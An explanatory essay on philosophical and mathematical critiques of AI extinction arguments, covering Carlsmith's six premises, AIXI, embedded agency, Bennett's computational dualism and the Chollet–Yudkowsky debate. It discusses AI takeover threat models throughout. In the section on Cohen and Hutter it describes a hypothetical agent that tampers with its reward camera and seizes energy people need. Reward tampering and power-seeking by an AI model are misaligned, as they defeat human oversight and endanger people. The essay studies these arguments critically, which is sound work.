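# Critiques of the agency assumptions in arguments for AI extinction risk

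## The extinction argument and the kind of agent it assumes

According to the extinction argument, capable AI agents with unintended goals would seek power, and in gaining it they would disempower or kill humanity. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky have all made versions of it in books. Many objections concern timing, or how hard it would be to give a machine the right goals. A smaller group of objections concerns the word "agent". Critics who raise these think the argument assumes a mind that stands outside the world and acts on it, much as a player stands outside a video game. But any AI system that someone could build is a physical thing that runs on chips in a building, draws power from a grid, and can break. Defenders reply either that the dangerous agents would also be physical parts of the world, or that the argument doesn't need agents at all.

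How much hangs on the word depends on where it enters the argument, so the argument needs stating in full.

### Six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) so that readers could weigh each one separately. Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true. His own estimates gave an overall probability of about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. The premises cover the years up to 2070, though he notes that the main reasoning does not need a date.

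1. Possibility: people become able to build, at a cost someone will pay, AI systems with three properties. The systems beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans towards objectives, using models of the world. And those models are good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over humans would lead to.
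2. Incentives: there are strong reasons to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems of this kind that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they met in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems do meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and the damage is very large (he suggests more than a trillion dollars in total).
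5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The conclusion covers a little more than extinction, which is one of several possible outcomes. Premises 5 and 6 would also be satisfied if humanity survived but had no further say over its future.

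Premise 1 introduces the notion of an agent through its second property, which Carlsmith calls "agentic planning". Premises 2 and 3 are about the same systems, so they also rely on this notion. Premise 4 depends on it most, because the damage there comes from problems with a system's objectives, which only a system that has objectives can have. Premise 5 adds claims about scale and about whether humans correct the problem in time, but it still concerns the power-seeking in premise 4. Premise 6 is a value judgement and does not mention agents. Someone who rejects the argument's notion of an agent therefore disputes the first four premises directly and the fifth through the fourth.

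Carlsmith's argument assumes agents because an agent with the wrong objectives might work against the people trying to clean up the harm it causes, and might outsmart them. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to remove, but it does not actively oppose the cleanup. AI systems that never seek power can also do harm, but he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain that harm before it became existential.

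### Agents, goals, policies and instrumental convergence

An agent, in the sense the argument needs, is a system that uses a model of how its actions lead to outcomes to choose actions whose outcomes rate highly by some standard, called its goal or objective. Carlsmith's main example is a person who wants to go to New York, buys a ticket, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. He counts AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as an agentic planner, though its model of the world covers only the Go board. He excludes thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill because none of them does anything close to planning. He also excludes a language model that only writes a good business plan on request, because it does not produce the plan to achieve a goal of its own.

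Carlsmith's definition requires only that a system come close enough to planning for people to predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans. The system does not need an explicit formula for its goal, and the goal does not have to be simple, long-term or constant. An agent may also be made up of many parts that are not themselves agents.

A policy is a rule that fixes an agent's behaviour completely. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines it as a function from the history of actions and perceptions so far to the next action. A chess player's policy, for example, would give one reply to every possible game up to that point. Different goals may produce the same behaviour in every case anyone has tested, so the behaviour may not reveal the goal. Carlsmith borrows an example in which engineers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, using only mazes where a green arrow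 marks the exit. The system may have learned to look for exits or to look for green arrows, and nobody finds out which until the arrow is somewhere else. This is one way a capable system can end up with a goal its makers did not intend.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same means serve many different final goals. Whatever an agent's goal is, the agent will usually achieve more of it by continuing to exist, keeping that goal, becoming more capable and gaining resources. A planner that understands this has a reason to pursue those things even if no one asked it to. Carlsmith cites a rudimentary example in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide and seek. The rewards depended only on who saw whom, yet the players learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps because controlling them helped both sides.

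He presents the thesis as an empirical claim with conceivable exceptions. For example, a system running an electrical grid might plan cleverly to send all the power to town A, against its designers' wishes, but never consider plans that involve seizing more control. He also names the step from planning to power-seeking as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

Carlsmith defines the "inputs" in premises 3 and 4 as information that reaches a system through the channels its designers intended, such as a text prompt for a language model. Altering the numbers inside the network does not count as giving it an input. Similarly, he remarks, a soldier's loyalty need not withstand every kind of brain surgery. The definition puts a boundary around the system, and he concedes that this boundary may be hard to draw in places. The mathematics of ideal agents avoids this difficulty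 because the boundary is part of the definition of an agent.

### AIXI

The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. No computer could run it exactly, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat it as the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence. They compare the gap between AIXI and working AI to the gap between thermodynamics and engine design.

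In each cycle, AIXI sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a numerical reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) imagined AIXI controlling Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO. AIXI's actions would drive the robot's loudspeaker and limbs, its observations would come from the camera and microphone, and its reward would combine things like battery level with praise or punishment from a teacher.

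The agent does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate.

1. It discards every program that would have produced something other than what it has actually observed.
2. It gives each surviving program a weight, and shorter programs get more. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much.
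3. It works out what rewards each surviving program would return for each possible course of action.
4. It averages those rewards using the weights, and takes the action with the highest average, on the assumption that it will also choose as well as possible in every later cycle.

Hutter puts all this on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

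- $k$ is the present cycle and $m$ the last one, the end of the agent's life.
- $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the action, observation and reward of cycle $k$.
- $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight.
- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ is what comes out when it runs $q$ on the agent's actions. The condition under the last sum keeps only those programs whose output matches the given observations and rewards.
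- $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$ is the total reward from now to the end.
- Each $\sum$ over $o$ and $r$ averages over what the environment might send back, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see each result before it has to choose again. $\arg\max$ stands for the action that achieves the maximum.

Suppose, for example, that one cycle remains and only two programs fit the past, one of 3 bits and one of 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The left button gives a reward of 1 if the short program is the true one, and the right button gives 3 if the long program is. Otherwise, they give nothing. Left scores 1/8, or 0.125, and right scores 3/32, or about 0.094, so AIXI presses left. If the right button gave 5, it would score about 0.156, and AIXI would press it even though the long program is less likely to be true.

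AIXI explores without a separate rule for curiosity, because an action that settles which program is true tends to raise later rewards and so scores well. It stops exploring once it has learned enough. AIXI is optimal on average. Genewein and colleagues explain that another agent may do better in some particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward over all computable environments weighted by simplicity.

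The expression $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ places the agent outside the world. The program $q$ contains everything in the environment, including the room, the teacher, the weather and other people, but not whatever computes the $\arg\max$. The actions come from outside $q$ as finished inputs. Events inside $q$ can change what the agent observes, and so what it does next, but not how it chooses. There is a $\max$ at every future cycle up to $m$, so AIXI plans as if it will still be there to choose, whatever happens to the robot's head. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as "a Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They compare it to a person playing a video game who watches the screen and presses the buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him.

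There is also a mathematical reason why AIXI cannot find itself among its hypotheses. Every $q$ is a program, and no program computes AIXI. Genewein and colleagues list this among the theory's shortcomings: the agent falls outside its own class of environments, so it cannot consider itself a part of one, and it cannot recognise another AIXI there either. (When Hutter wrote in 2012 of an agent "embedded" in an unknown environment, he meant only that the two were connected.)

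An agent modelled this way, outside its environment and interacting with it only through fixed inputs and outputs, is called a Cartesian agent. AIXI is the purest example, but the assumption is common. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues observe in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, also treats an agent's policy as separate from the agent's world. They call such agents "decoupled".

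### Alexei and Emmy

An embedded agent, the opposite of a Cartesian agent, is a physical part of the environment it acts on. It is smaller than that environment, made of the same stuff, and can be changed by it. The term comes from Demski and Garrabrant (2019), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. In *Embedded Agency*, they explain it by comparing Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. They find four differences between the characters.

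Alexei has defined inputs and outputs, a screen and a controller. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, and ask what each possible press would lead to. Emmy has no such function, because her action is one more fact about the world that contains her. This makes it hard to say what choosing is. Suppose she can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. To work out what to expect if she takes the five, using the usual formula for conditional probability, she must divide by the probability that she takes it, which is zero. Some agents that reason by logical proof do worse. Given long enough to search, they prove the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing", and so they take the five. The sentence is then true, because they don't take the ten, and logic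 counts any "if" statement as true when its first half is false.

Copies also blur the boundary. Meulemans and colleagues discuss two identical AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. An agent that regards its choice as an intervention from outside will defect, while one that regards its choice as evidence of its twin's choice will cooperate and get a better result.

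The second difference is that Emmy is smaller than her world. Alexei can hold a complete model of his game in his head, along with models of every other game he might be playing. A complete model of Emmy's world would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is. She therefore cannot store even one full hypothesis about her world, while AIXI can consider an unlimited number. Demski and Garrabrant do not think approximation would solve this problem, because the known proofs that AIXI acts well assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, and for Emmy it never is.

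Alexei also doesn't need to think about himself. He gets better at the game without changing his brain. Emmy can reason about how she works and change it, or build a smarter successor, but then she has to make sure that the new version still wants what she wanted.

Finally, Alexei can treat himself as a single, indivisible thing that never changes, while Emmy is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her. Those parts can fail or work against each other. For example, if she sets up a subroutine to make money for some larger purpose, it may pursue money at the expense of that purpose. AIXI has a mathematical version of Alexei's special status because it is incomputable, which makes it computationally more powerful than any world it can consider.

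The differences depend on one another. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts, and her inputs and outputs are not well defined because a world much larger than she is has room for copies of her.

Demski and Garrabrant did not offer this as a criticism of the extinction argument. They wanted a theory of agents like Emmy as good as the one AIXI supplies for agents like Alexei, and said in 2019 that nobody had one. Parts of such a theory now exist. Meulemans and colleagues, for instance, define ideal agents that predict their own actions along with their perceptions, and so must learn about themselves as they learn about everything else.

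### Two ways to object

The extinction argument is defeasible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains as rationally compelling without being deductively valid. Its premises support the conclusion, but further information could remove that support. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways this can happen, and his own *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates them with swans. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells her that some are not. His remark is a rebutting objection because it gives her a reason to think her conclusion is false. Next Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting objection because it removes the support for a conclusion, in this case Herbert's claim, without showing that the conclusion is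 false. Herbert may still be right by luck, but she no longer has any reason to rely on what he said. If she accepts Simon's remark, her remaining evidence supports her original belief that all swans are white.

The critics share an objection to the extinction argument that is similar in kind to Simon's. They hold that the reasons for expecting a capable agent to seek power come from thinking about Cartesian agents, which have a goal fixed from outside, a world presented to them as a set of options, and an intelligence that can grow without limit while everything else stays the same. Every real AI system is embedded, so the critics think conclusions about Cartesian agents do not carry over to it. They disagree about what fails to carry over. Some say that "superintelligence" has no clear meaning for software considered apart from a body and a world. Others say that intelligence depends on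 its surroundings and cannot be scaled up alone, or that only living things, which produce and maintain themselves, have goals of their own in the sense the argument requires. A person could accept any of these claims and still fear AI for other reasons.

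## The objection that software superintelligence is ill-defined

A program does nothing until a machine runs it, and what it does then depends on the machine. In his computer science doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2025) argues that this makes the idea of a software intelligence flawed. Descartes thought that an immaterial mind moved the body through the pineal gland, which translated between the two. In Bennett's view, much of AI theory repeats this mistake, which he calls "computational dualism", by treating software as the mind and hardware as the body that translates between the software and the world. If he is right, the claim that some program would be superintelligent is incomplete unless it specifies the machine running the program.

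His schema has three parts, one inside another:

$$f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

Here $f_1$ is the program, $f_2$ is the hardware that turns the program into behaviour, and $f_3$ is the environment, which turns the behaviour into success (1) or failure (0). The same $f_1$ can succeed with one $f_2$ and fail with another.

Suppose, for example, that a program outputs 1 in its first cycle, then repeats its last output if that earned a point and switches if it didn't. One machine turns a 1 into a step left and a 0 into a step right, and a second machine does the reverse. In a world where stepping left always earns a point and stepping right earns nothing, the program scores 100 out of 100 on the first machine. On the second, it steps right, earns nothing, switches, and finishes with 99. Now add a trapdoor on the right, so that a single step right prevents the program from earning any more points. The program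 still scores 100 on the first machine but scores 0 on the second. Since the same code gets different scores on different machines, the code alone has no score.

### Leike and Hutter on universal priors

Bennett's mathematical support comes from Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which examines the universal Turing machine $U$ in the definition of AIXI. AIXI's weights depend on the length of programs, which depends on the language they are written in, and $U$ serves as that language. Bennett gives the example of a language with a built-in function for Fibonacci numbers, which can print the first hundred with one short call, while another language needs the whole procedure spelled out. In 2012 Hutter had called AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined", although the definition does not specify $U$.

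The choice of $U$ has little effect on prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so changing the machine adds at most the translator's length to any program. When Solomonoff's method, which AIXI extends, predicts a computable sequence, its errors never exceed a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence. A new machine can therefore add only a limited number of errors. The predictor recovers because it receives the next symbol regardless of what it predicted, and each error eliminates the programs that predicted the wrong symbol.

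An agent gets no such correction, since it sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter use two constructions to show how serious this problem can be, one of which applies to agents with a finite lifetime. They design a machine on which every environment comes in many equally weighted versions, with the agent's two buttons swapped in different cycles. For each version in which pressing the left button gives a reward, there is another in which pressing the right one does, so every action has the same average reward. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

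The other construction makes the agent dogmatic. The designer picks any computable policy, such as always pressing left, and adds to the agent's hypotheses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. (Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.) While the agent keeps pressing left, the new environment predicts exactly what the other hypotheses jointly predict, so no observation can lower its weight. That weight is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number the designer chooses, and the other hypotheses share the remaining $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the new environment has a weight of about 0.91, and the agent expects at most about 0.09 from pressing right. If it expects 0.2 from pressing left, it will never press right, even if pressing right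 would give a reward of 1 every time.

The two machines can differ very little. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only about four extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, and a pure predictor would make only a few more errors as a result. The threat works because AIXI plans ahead. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. But if AIXI maximizes only the next reward, it predicts well, because a threat to later rewards no longer affects its choices.

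These results also undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent. That claim relies on Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which also weights environments by simplicity and so needs a reference machine too. AIXI scores highest if it uses the same machine as the measure. Otherwise its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, and on some machines a policy of doing nothing scores almost the maximum. In one example, the first move leads either to full reward forever or to none, and every policy scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory".

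Ruling out the bad machines as unnatural requires a definition of a natural machine. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers requiring a short translator to some reference machine, but finds that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Extra exploration helps more. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that explores enough to approach the best available reward, on average over time, whatever machine it uses. However, the agent must sometimes take actions that it knows are likely to lose it a great deal of reward, and it can meet the standard by falling into a trap where the best available reward is close to zero. Their main exception is environments in which the agent can always get back to where it was. There, an agent with a long enough horizon learns to act well, much as the program in the example above lost only one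 point when there was no trapdoor.

### What carries over to a real computer

Less of this applies to real systems than Bennett suggests. $U$ is the language in which the agent measures simplicity, so it is part of the agent's definition, not the hardware that runs the agent. An engineer who wrote an approximation to AIXI would set $U$ in the code, and moving the code to another chip would not change it. Hardware does matter in the way that the example of left and right illustrates, but the score there is undefined only until someone specifies the machine. The extinction argument is about systems that people build and deploy, and those always have hardware. A particular program on a particular computer, with particular motors or network connections, does definite things that its makers can measure. If the wiring swapped left and right, they would probably notice and fix it.

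The relativity of AIXI is also no reason to expect safety. The dogmatic construction works for any computable policy that earns enough reward, so some priors would make AIXI do nothing and others would make it acquire resources. Leike and Hutter remove a reason for treating AIXI's behaviour as a forecast of what any sufficiently advanced system would do. This is a fairly good undercutting objection to arguments that go straight from AIXI to real machines. Bennett's conclusion that AI will be safer than people think is a rebutting objection, and it needs a separate argument.

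### Weakness instead of simplicity

That argument comes from Bennett's enactivist replacement for AIXI. Enactivism is the view that mind, body and environment form one process. In the dualist order, the program sits inside an interpreter, which sits inside an environment. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Bennett instead makes cognition part of the environment and moves interpretation outside the environment. He thinks talking about hardware instead of software would not be enough, because physical laws determine what hardware does just as hardware determines what software does, and nobody can know whether there is a further layer underneath. He therefore wants claims that hold whatever the bottom layer is.

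*The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) defines four notions in terms of possible states of the world and facts that hold in some states but not others.

- An abstraction layer is the finite vocabulary of facts that a given body or machine can express. A statement is a set of those facts that can hold together.
- A task consists of some situations and the correct ways to complete them. In chess, a situation could be a position, and a correct completion a run of moves from there that ends in a win.
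- A hypothesis for a task is a statement that, when combined with the situations, leaves exactly the correct completions.
- The weakness of a hypothesis is the number of statements that include it. A weak hypothesis rules out little.

Weakness is different from simplicity. The sentence "All things are blue crabs" is short but not weak, because it rules out nearly everything. Bennett proves this difference with a toy language of six statements and a task that two hypotheses fit. One hypothesis contains a single fact and is part of two of the six statements, and a learner that prefers short hypotheses picks it. The other contains two facts and is part of four statements, and a learner that prefers weak hypotheses picks that one.

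He argues that the weak choice is more likely to generalise, meaning that it will still work on a larger task of which the learner has seen only a part. Let $n$ be the number of possible completions that lie outside the known task, and let $k$ be the number of these that the hypothesis allows. The larger task might add any subset of the $n$, and the hypothesis survives only if it allows everything in that subset. If all subsets are equally likely, the probability that it survives is

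$$\frac{2^k}{2^n}$$

With ten outside completions, a hypothesis that allows seven of them has a 1 in 8 chance of carrying over, and one that allows nine has a 1 in 2 chance.

Bennett tested this on binary addition and multiplication, using 8-bit strings made of four bits of input and four of output. A program received some of the 16 correct strings and then had to reconstruct all 16 from copies with one bit missing. With 14 examples of addition, the weakest hypothesis succeeded in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%. With six examples, the rates were 11% and 10% for addition, and 5% and 1% for multiplication. Across his reported results, the weakest hypothesis generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest.

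These are very small problems, and the proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. AIXI instead assumes that simple environments are more likely than complicated ones. Neither result refutes the other, and which is the better guide depends on what the world is like. Bennett's approach was also meant to be objective, but weakness depends on the vocabulary just as length depends on the language. He grants in his thesis that the weakness of a policy may be as subjective as its complexity, but replies that preferring weakness still has objectively different consequences.

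### From an upper bound to safety

Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples. His upper bound is the most intelligent system possible for a given task, which would have the vocabulary that allows the weakest correct hypothesis and would choose that hypothesis. A vocabulary that contained every fact would reach this bound, but no physical system can have one, because a bounded region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. Very large vocabularies would also make tasks intractable. In 2024, Bennett concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be safer but more limited than theorists had supposed.

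"More limited" follows if the comparison is with AIXI, which is incomputable anyway, but "safer" does not. A limit on intelligence protects people only if it is low, and the proof doesn't establish whether the limit is above or below the human level. Human brains are finite too, so the same limit applies to them, and a machine could fall far short of it and still be far more intelligent than any human. AlphaGo ran on finite hardware and beat the world champion at Go, a result that Bennett cites.

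Bennett's definition of intelligence also separates his objection from the extinction argument, which is about skill. He accepts that any system that learns can eventually reach any level of skill with enough resources, and he counts a system as less intelligent only because it needs more of them. Carlsmith's first premise requires systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, whether they learned from ten examples or ten billion. Bennett also describes his results on efficient learning as useful for building artificial superintelligence, which makes it hard to read them as reassurance.

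The thesis's more relevant claim is that living things learn more efficiently than computers because they adapt at lower levels, down to their cells, while a computer's hardware stays fixed. If that is right, present designs will need more data and energy than an animal would to learn the same skill. This could slow AI down or make it expensive, but it would not keep AI below the human level, and engineers might change the design.

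### An agent that tampers with its reward

Bennett named *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) as rigorous research on the risks of AGI that nonetheless rests on computational dualism. The paper analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from its observations, and finds that the agent can never distinguish the message it receives from what the message is about. If people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

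Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box and that its reward is the number the camera sees. It can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, so it drops the first hypothesis and from then on tries to control what the camera sees. It can always use more energy to make the camera a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays or people who might remove the paper. Humans then have to compete with it for energy, and if they lose, they have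 none left to grow food.

In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen lists and defends the argument's six assumptions and explains how each could fail.

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about its environment. It might fail to think up any about the source of its reward if it were not trying to get reward.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them. An agent that its designers kept close to imitating humans might not.
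3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward is the physical signal. An agent that had only ever seen chessboards probably would have one.
4. Experiments to separate the two hypotheses are possible, and cheap according to both. They look expensive to an agent that cares only about the near future.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule an achievement out, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough range of actions. Sealing the agent and its operator in a room might supply such an argument.
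6. The agent can beat a less capable opponent in a game, if winning is possible at all. It would fail if a very advanced agent still had trouble outwitting people in a contest for resources and infrastructure, which Cohen seriously doubts.

None of the six assumptions requires a mind outside the world. People are physical parts of their environment, and they still think up hypotheses, run experiments and win contests. The argument even depends on the camera being a physical object within the agent's reach, since otherwise the agent could not tamper with its reward signal.

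Bennett's objection has most force against the third and fourth assumptions, because the choice of prior supplies a bias. An agent with the right dogmatic prior would never hold up the paper, because it would expect disaster if it did. Cohen replies that an agent that dismissed this hypothesis without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable ones, which would make it less competent. That seems generally right, but a designer might be able to build in one narrow bias without the others. Cohen does not treat these assumptions as certain. In odds he describes as deliberately optimistic, he gives a 25% chance that the third fails for at least 35% of the very advanced agents people run without trying to avoid the problem, and a 30% chance that the fourth fails for at least 30% of them.

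A different criticism of the first assumption is that a system trained with rewards may not try to get reward. Critics point out that humans learn partly through dopamine but mostly don't spend their lives trying to maximise it. Cohen answers that humans also have innate drives that they didn't learn through reward. He adds that an agent which does well at unfamiliar tasks has to work out what produces reward and then do it. This dispute matters more to the argument than dualism does, because it is about whether training produces the kind of goal the argument describes.

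The list omits the closest thing to a dualist premise, which is that a false reward signal leaves the agent's reasoning intact. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an account of the same research, the agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera and becomes addicted to the result. Unlike a heroin addict, it goes on reasoning as well as before. This is true by definition if the agent's reasoning lies outside the world. But if the agent is a physical system that keeps adjusting itself in response to reward, a constant false signal might also change how it reasons, perhaps for the worse. An agent clever enough to foresee this could guard against it, so the point weakens the argument without defeating it.

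Cohen does not claim that human-level AI would be an existential danger, except by helping to create something more advanced. Bennett's upper bound would therefore answer him if it were below the level at which an AI could take over the infrastructure people would need to stop it, but Bennett has not shown that the bound is that low.

### Bennett's case against the orthogonality thesis

In his thesis, Bennett also attacks the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence and goals are independent. Defenders of the extinction argument use it to explain how a very capable system could have a goal that nobody wanted. He again uses $f_3(f_2(f_1))$ in his proof. For any environment, there is some hardware that would succeed whatever software it ran, because its wiring already does the right thing. There is also, for any software, some hardware on which it would fail. Intelligence therefore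 depends on the body. A given program in a given body also succeeds only in some environments. Bennett counts goals as part of the environment, so the body restricts goals as well.

The proof shows that no program is good at everything regardless of its body. Few defenders of the extinction argument need to deny that. Their argument requires that some capable system, in some actual body, could pursue an unwanted goal, and the theorem leaves this open. One step of the proof is that for any program and body, there is an environment, with its own goals, in which they do as well as possible. The proof doesn't require those goals to be good for people.

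Chris Fields and colleagues have criticized the formalism in print for describing attention without locating it at any boundary between a system and its surroundings. Bennett answers that an abstraction layer is such a boundary, because it contains everything that a bounded system can express. He calls safety tangential to the thesis but offers some advice about it. Engineers usually try to make the AI respect legal and moral limits, and he thinks they should also redesign the systems it interacts with, so that good outcomes do not depend on the AI alone.

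## The objection that intelligence depends on its surroundings

Bennett's upper bound is about how intelligent a system could ever become. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, instead denied that an AI could rapidly become far more intelligent by improving itself, in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965 that such an explosion could happen, and the idea is still central to many warnings about AI. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, finds it in two prominent warnings from 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In both, an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence, and then to lethal misalignment.

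Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responds to Chollet's essay passage by passage. Yudkowsky argues that Chollet's reasons don't rule out an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't try to prove that one will happen.

### Chollet's case

Chollet rejects a story in which someone builds a "seed AI" that is slightly better than humans at solving problems in general. It designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and humans soon fall far behind. He objects that this treats intelligence as a "brain in jar" that could grow without limit whatever its situation. He argues that every known intelligent system is specialised, and that human intelligence is specialised for being human just as an octopus's is for being an octopus. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more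 than a few days, because it is adapted to a body with hands that can grab, a mouth that can suck and eyes on a head that moves. He adds that children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence, and can't acquire language when they return to civilisation.

Chollet argues that improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and leaving everything else as it was. His evidence is that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have proportionally exceptional achievements. If achievement depended only on the brain, he argues, they would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world. He thinks the environment is the bottleneck, since most human ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and the rest of culture. Ten thousand years ago, someone with the same potential would have had one language of fewer than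 5,000 words, no writing and little to learn from.

Chollet concludes that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that this AI, like a single person, will be unable to build something greater than itself. It will contribute to civilisation, which will use it to make better AI. That loop has been running for a long time, and there are others like it, such as robots helping to make better robots and money making more money. He thinks all these loops produce roughly linear progress or level off, because when one part improves, other parts hold it back.

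### Three claims

Chollet's essay, and two related arguments discussed below, combine three claims that need separate answers:

1. Capability needs an environment.
2. The environment limits how fast or how far capability can grow.
3. AI will go on depending on humans.

A defender of the extinction argument can accept that capability needs an environment. They can also accept that the environment slows growth, because none of Carlsmith's six premises mentions an intelligence explosion. Systems that took thirty years to become better than the best humans at strategy or persuasion would still satisfy the first premise, though people would have longer to notice and correct problems. But the defender must deny that the environment will keep AI at or near the human level in the skills that bring power.

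An AI's lasting dependence on humans matters most if the predicted outcome is extinction, since an AI that killed the people who kept it running would soon stop working. It matters less if the outcome is permanent disempowerment, since rulers have often depended on the labour of people who had no say in how they were ruled.

### Whether capability needs an environment

Chollet supports this claim with the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. For example, if all eight sequences of three coin flips are equally likely, two heads are as likely to be followed by heads as by tails, so no rule for predicting the third flip can be right more than half the time on average. Chollet infers that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

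Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it has no bearing on AI, because it gives worlds without any pattern as much weight as worlds like this one. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting a coin that may be biased. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives

$$P(\text{next flip is heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. A fixed estimate of 73% does better if the coin has exactly that bias, but Laplace's rule gets close to 73% within a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn that a different coin lands heads 7% of the time. A human is more general still and can notice that a coin is alternating between heads and tails, while Laplace's rule keeps giving about 50%. Solomonoff's method would find any pattern that a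 short program can produce. None of these methods does much worse than guessing if the flips are random. In a world with patterns, then, some methods are more general than others, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of minds. Humans were able to walk on the Moon, for example, because what they had learned on Earth still held there.

This rebuts the argument from the theorem, but not the one about bodies and upbringing. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience and disputes how much. He expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to fly planes. He also suggests that human brains may need culture to develop only because culture was always there, so brains that could develop without it had no evolutionary advantage. His favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself, without any human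 games, and surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

AlphaGo Zero is a good but narrow example. It still needed an environment, but its makers could easily supply one and run it very fast. Because Go has exact rules, a computer can simulate the entire game and determine the winner immediately. Whether the same is possible for science or politics depends on those fields.

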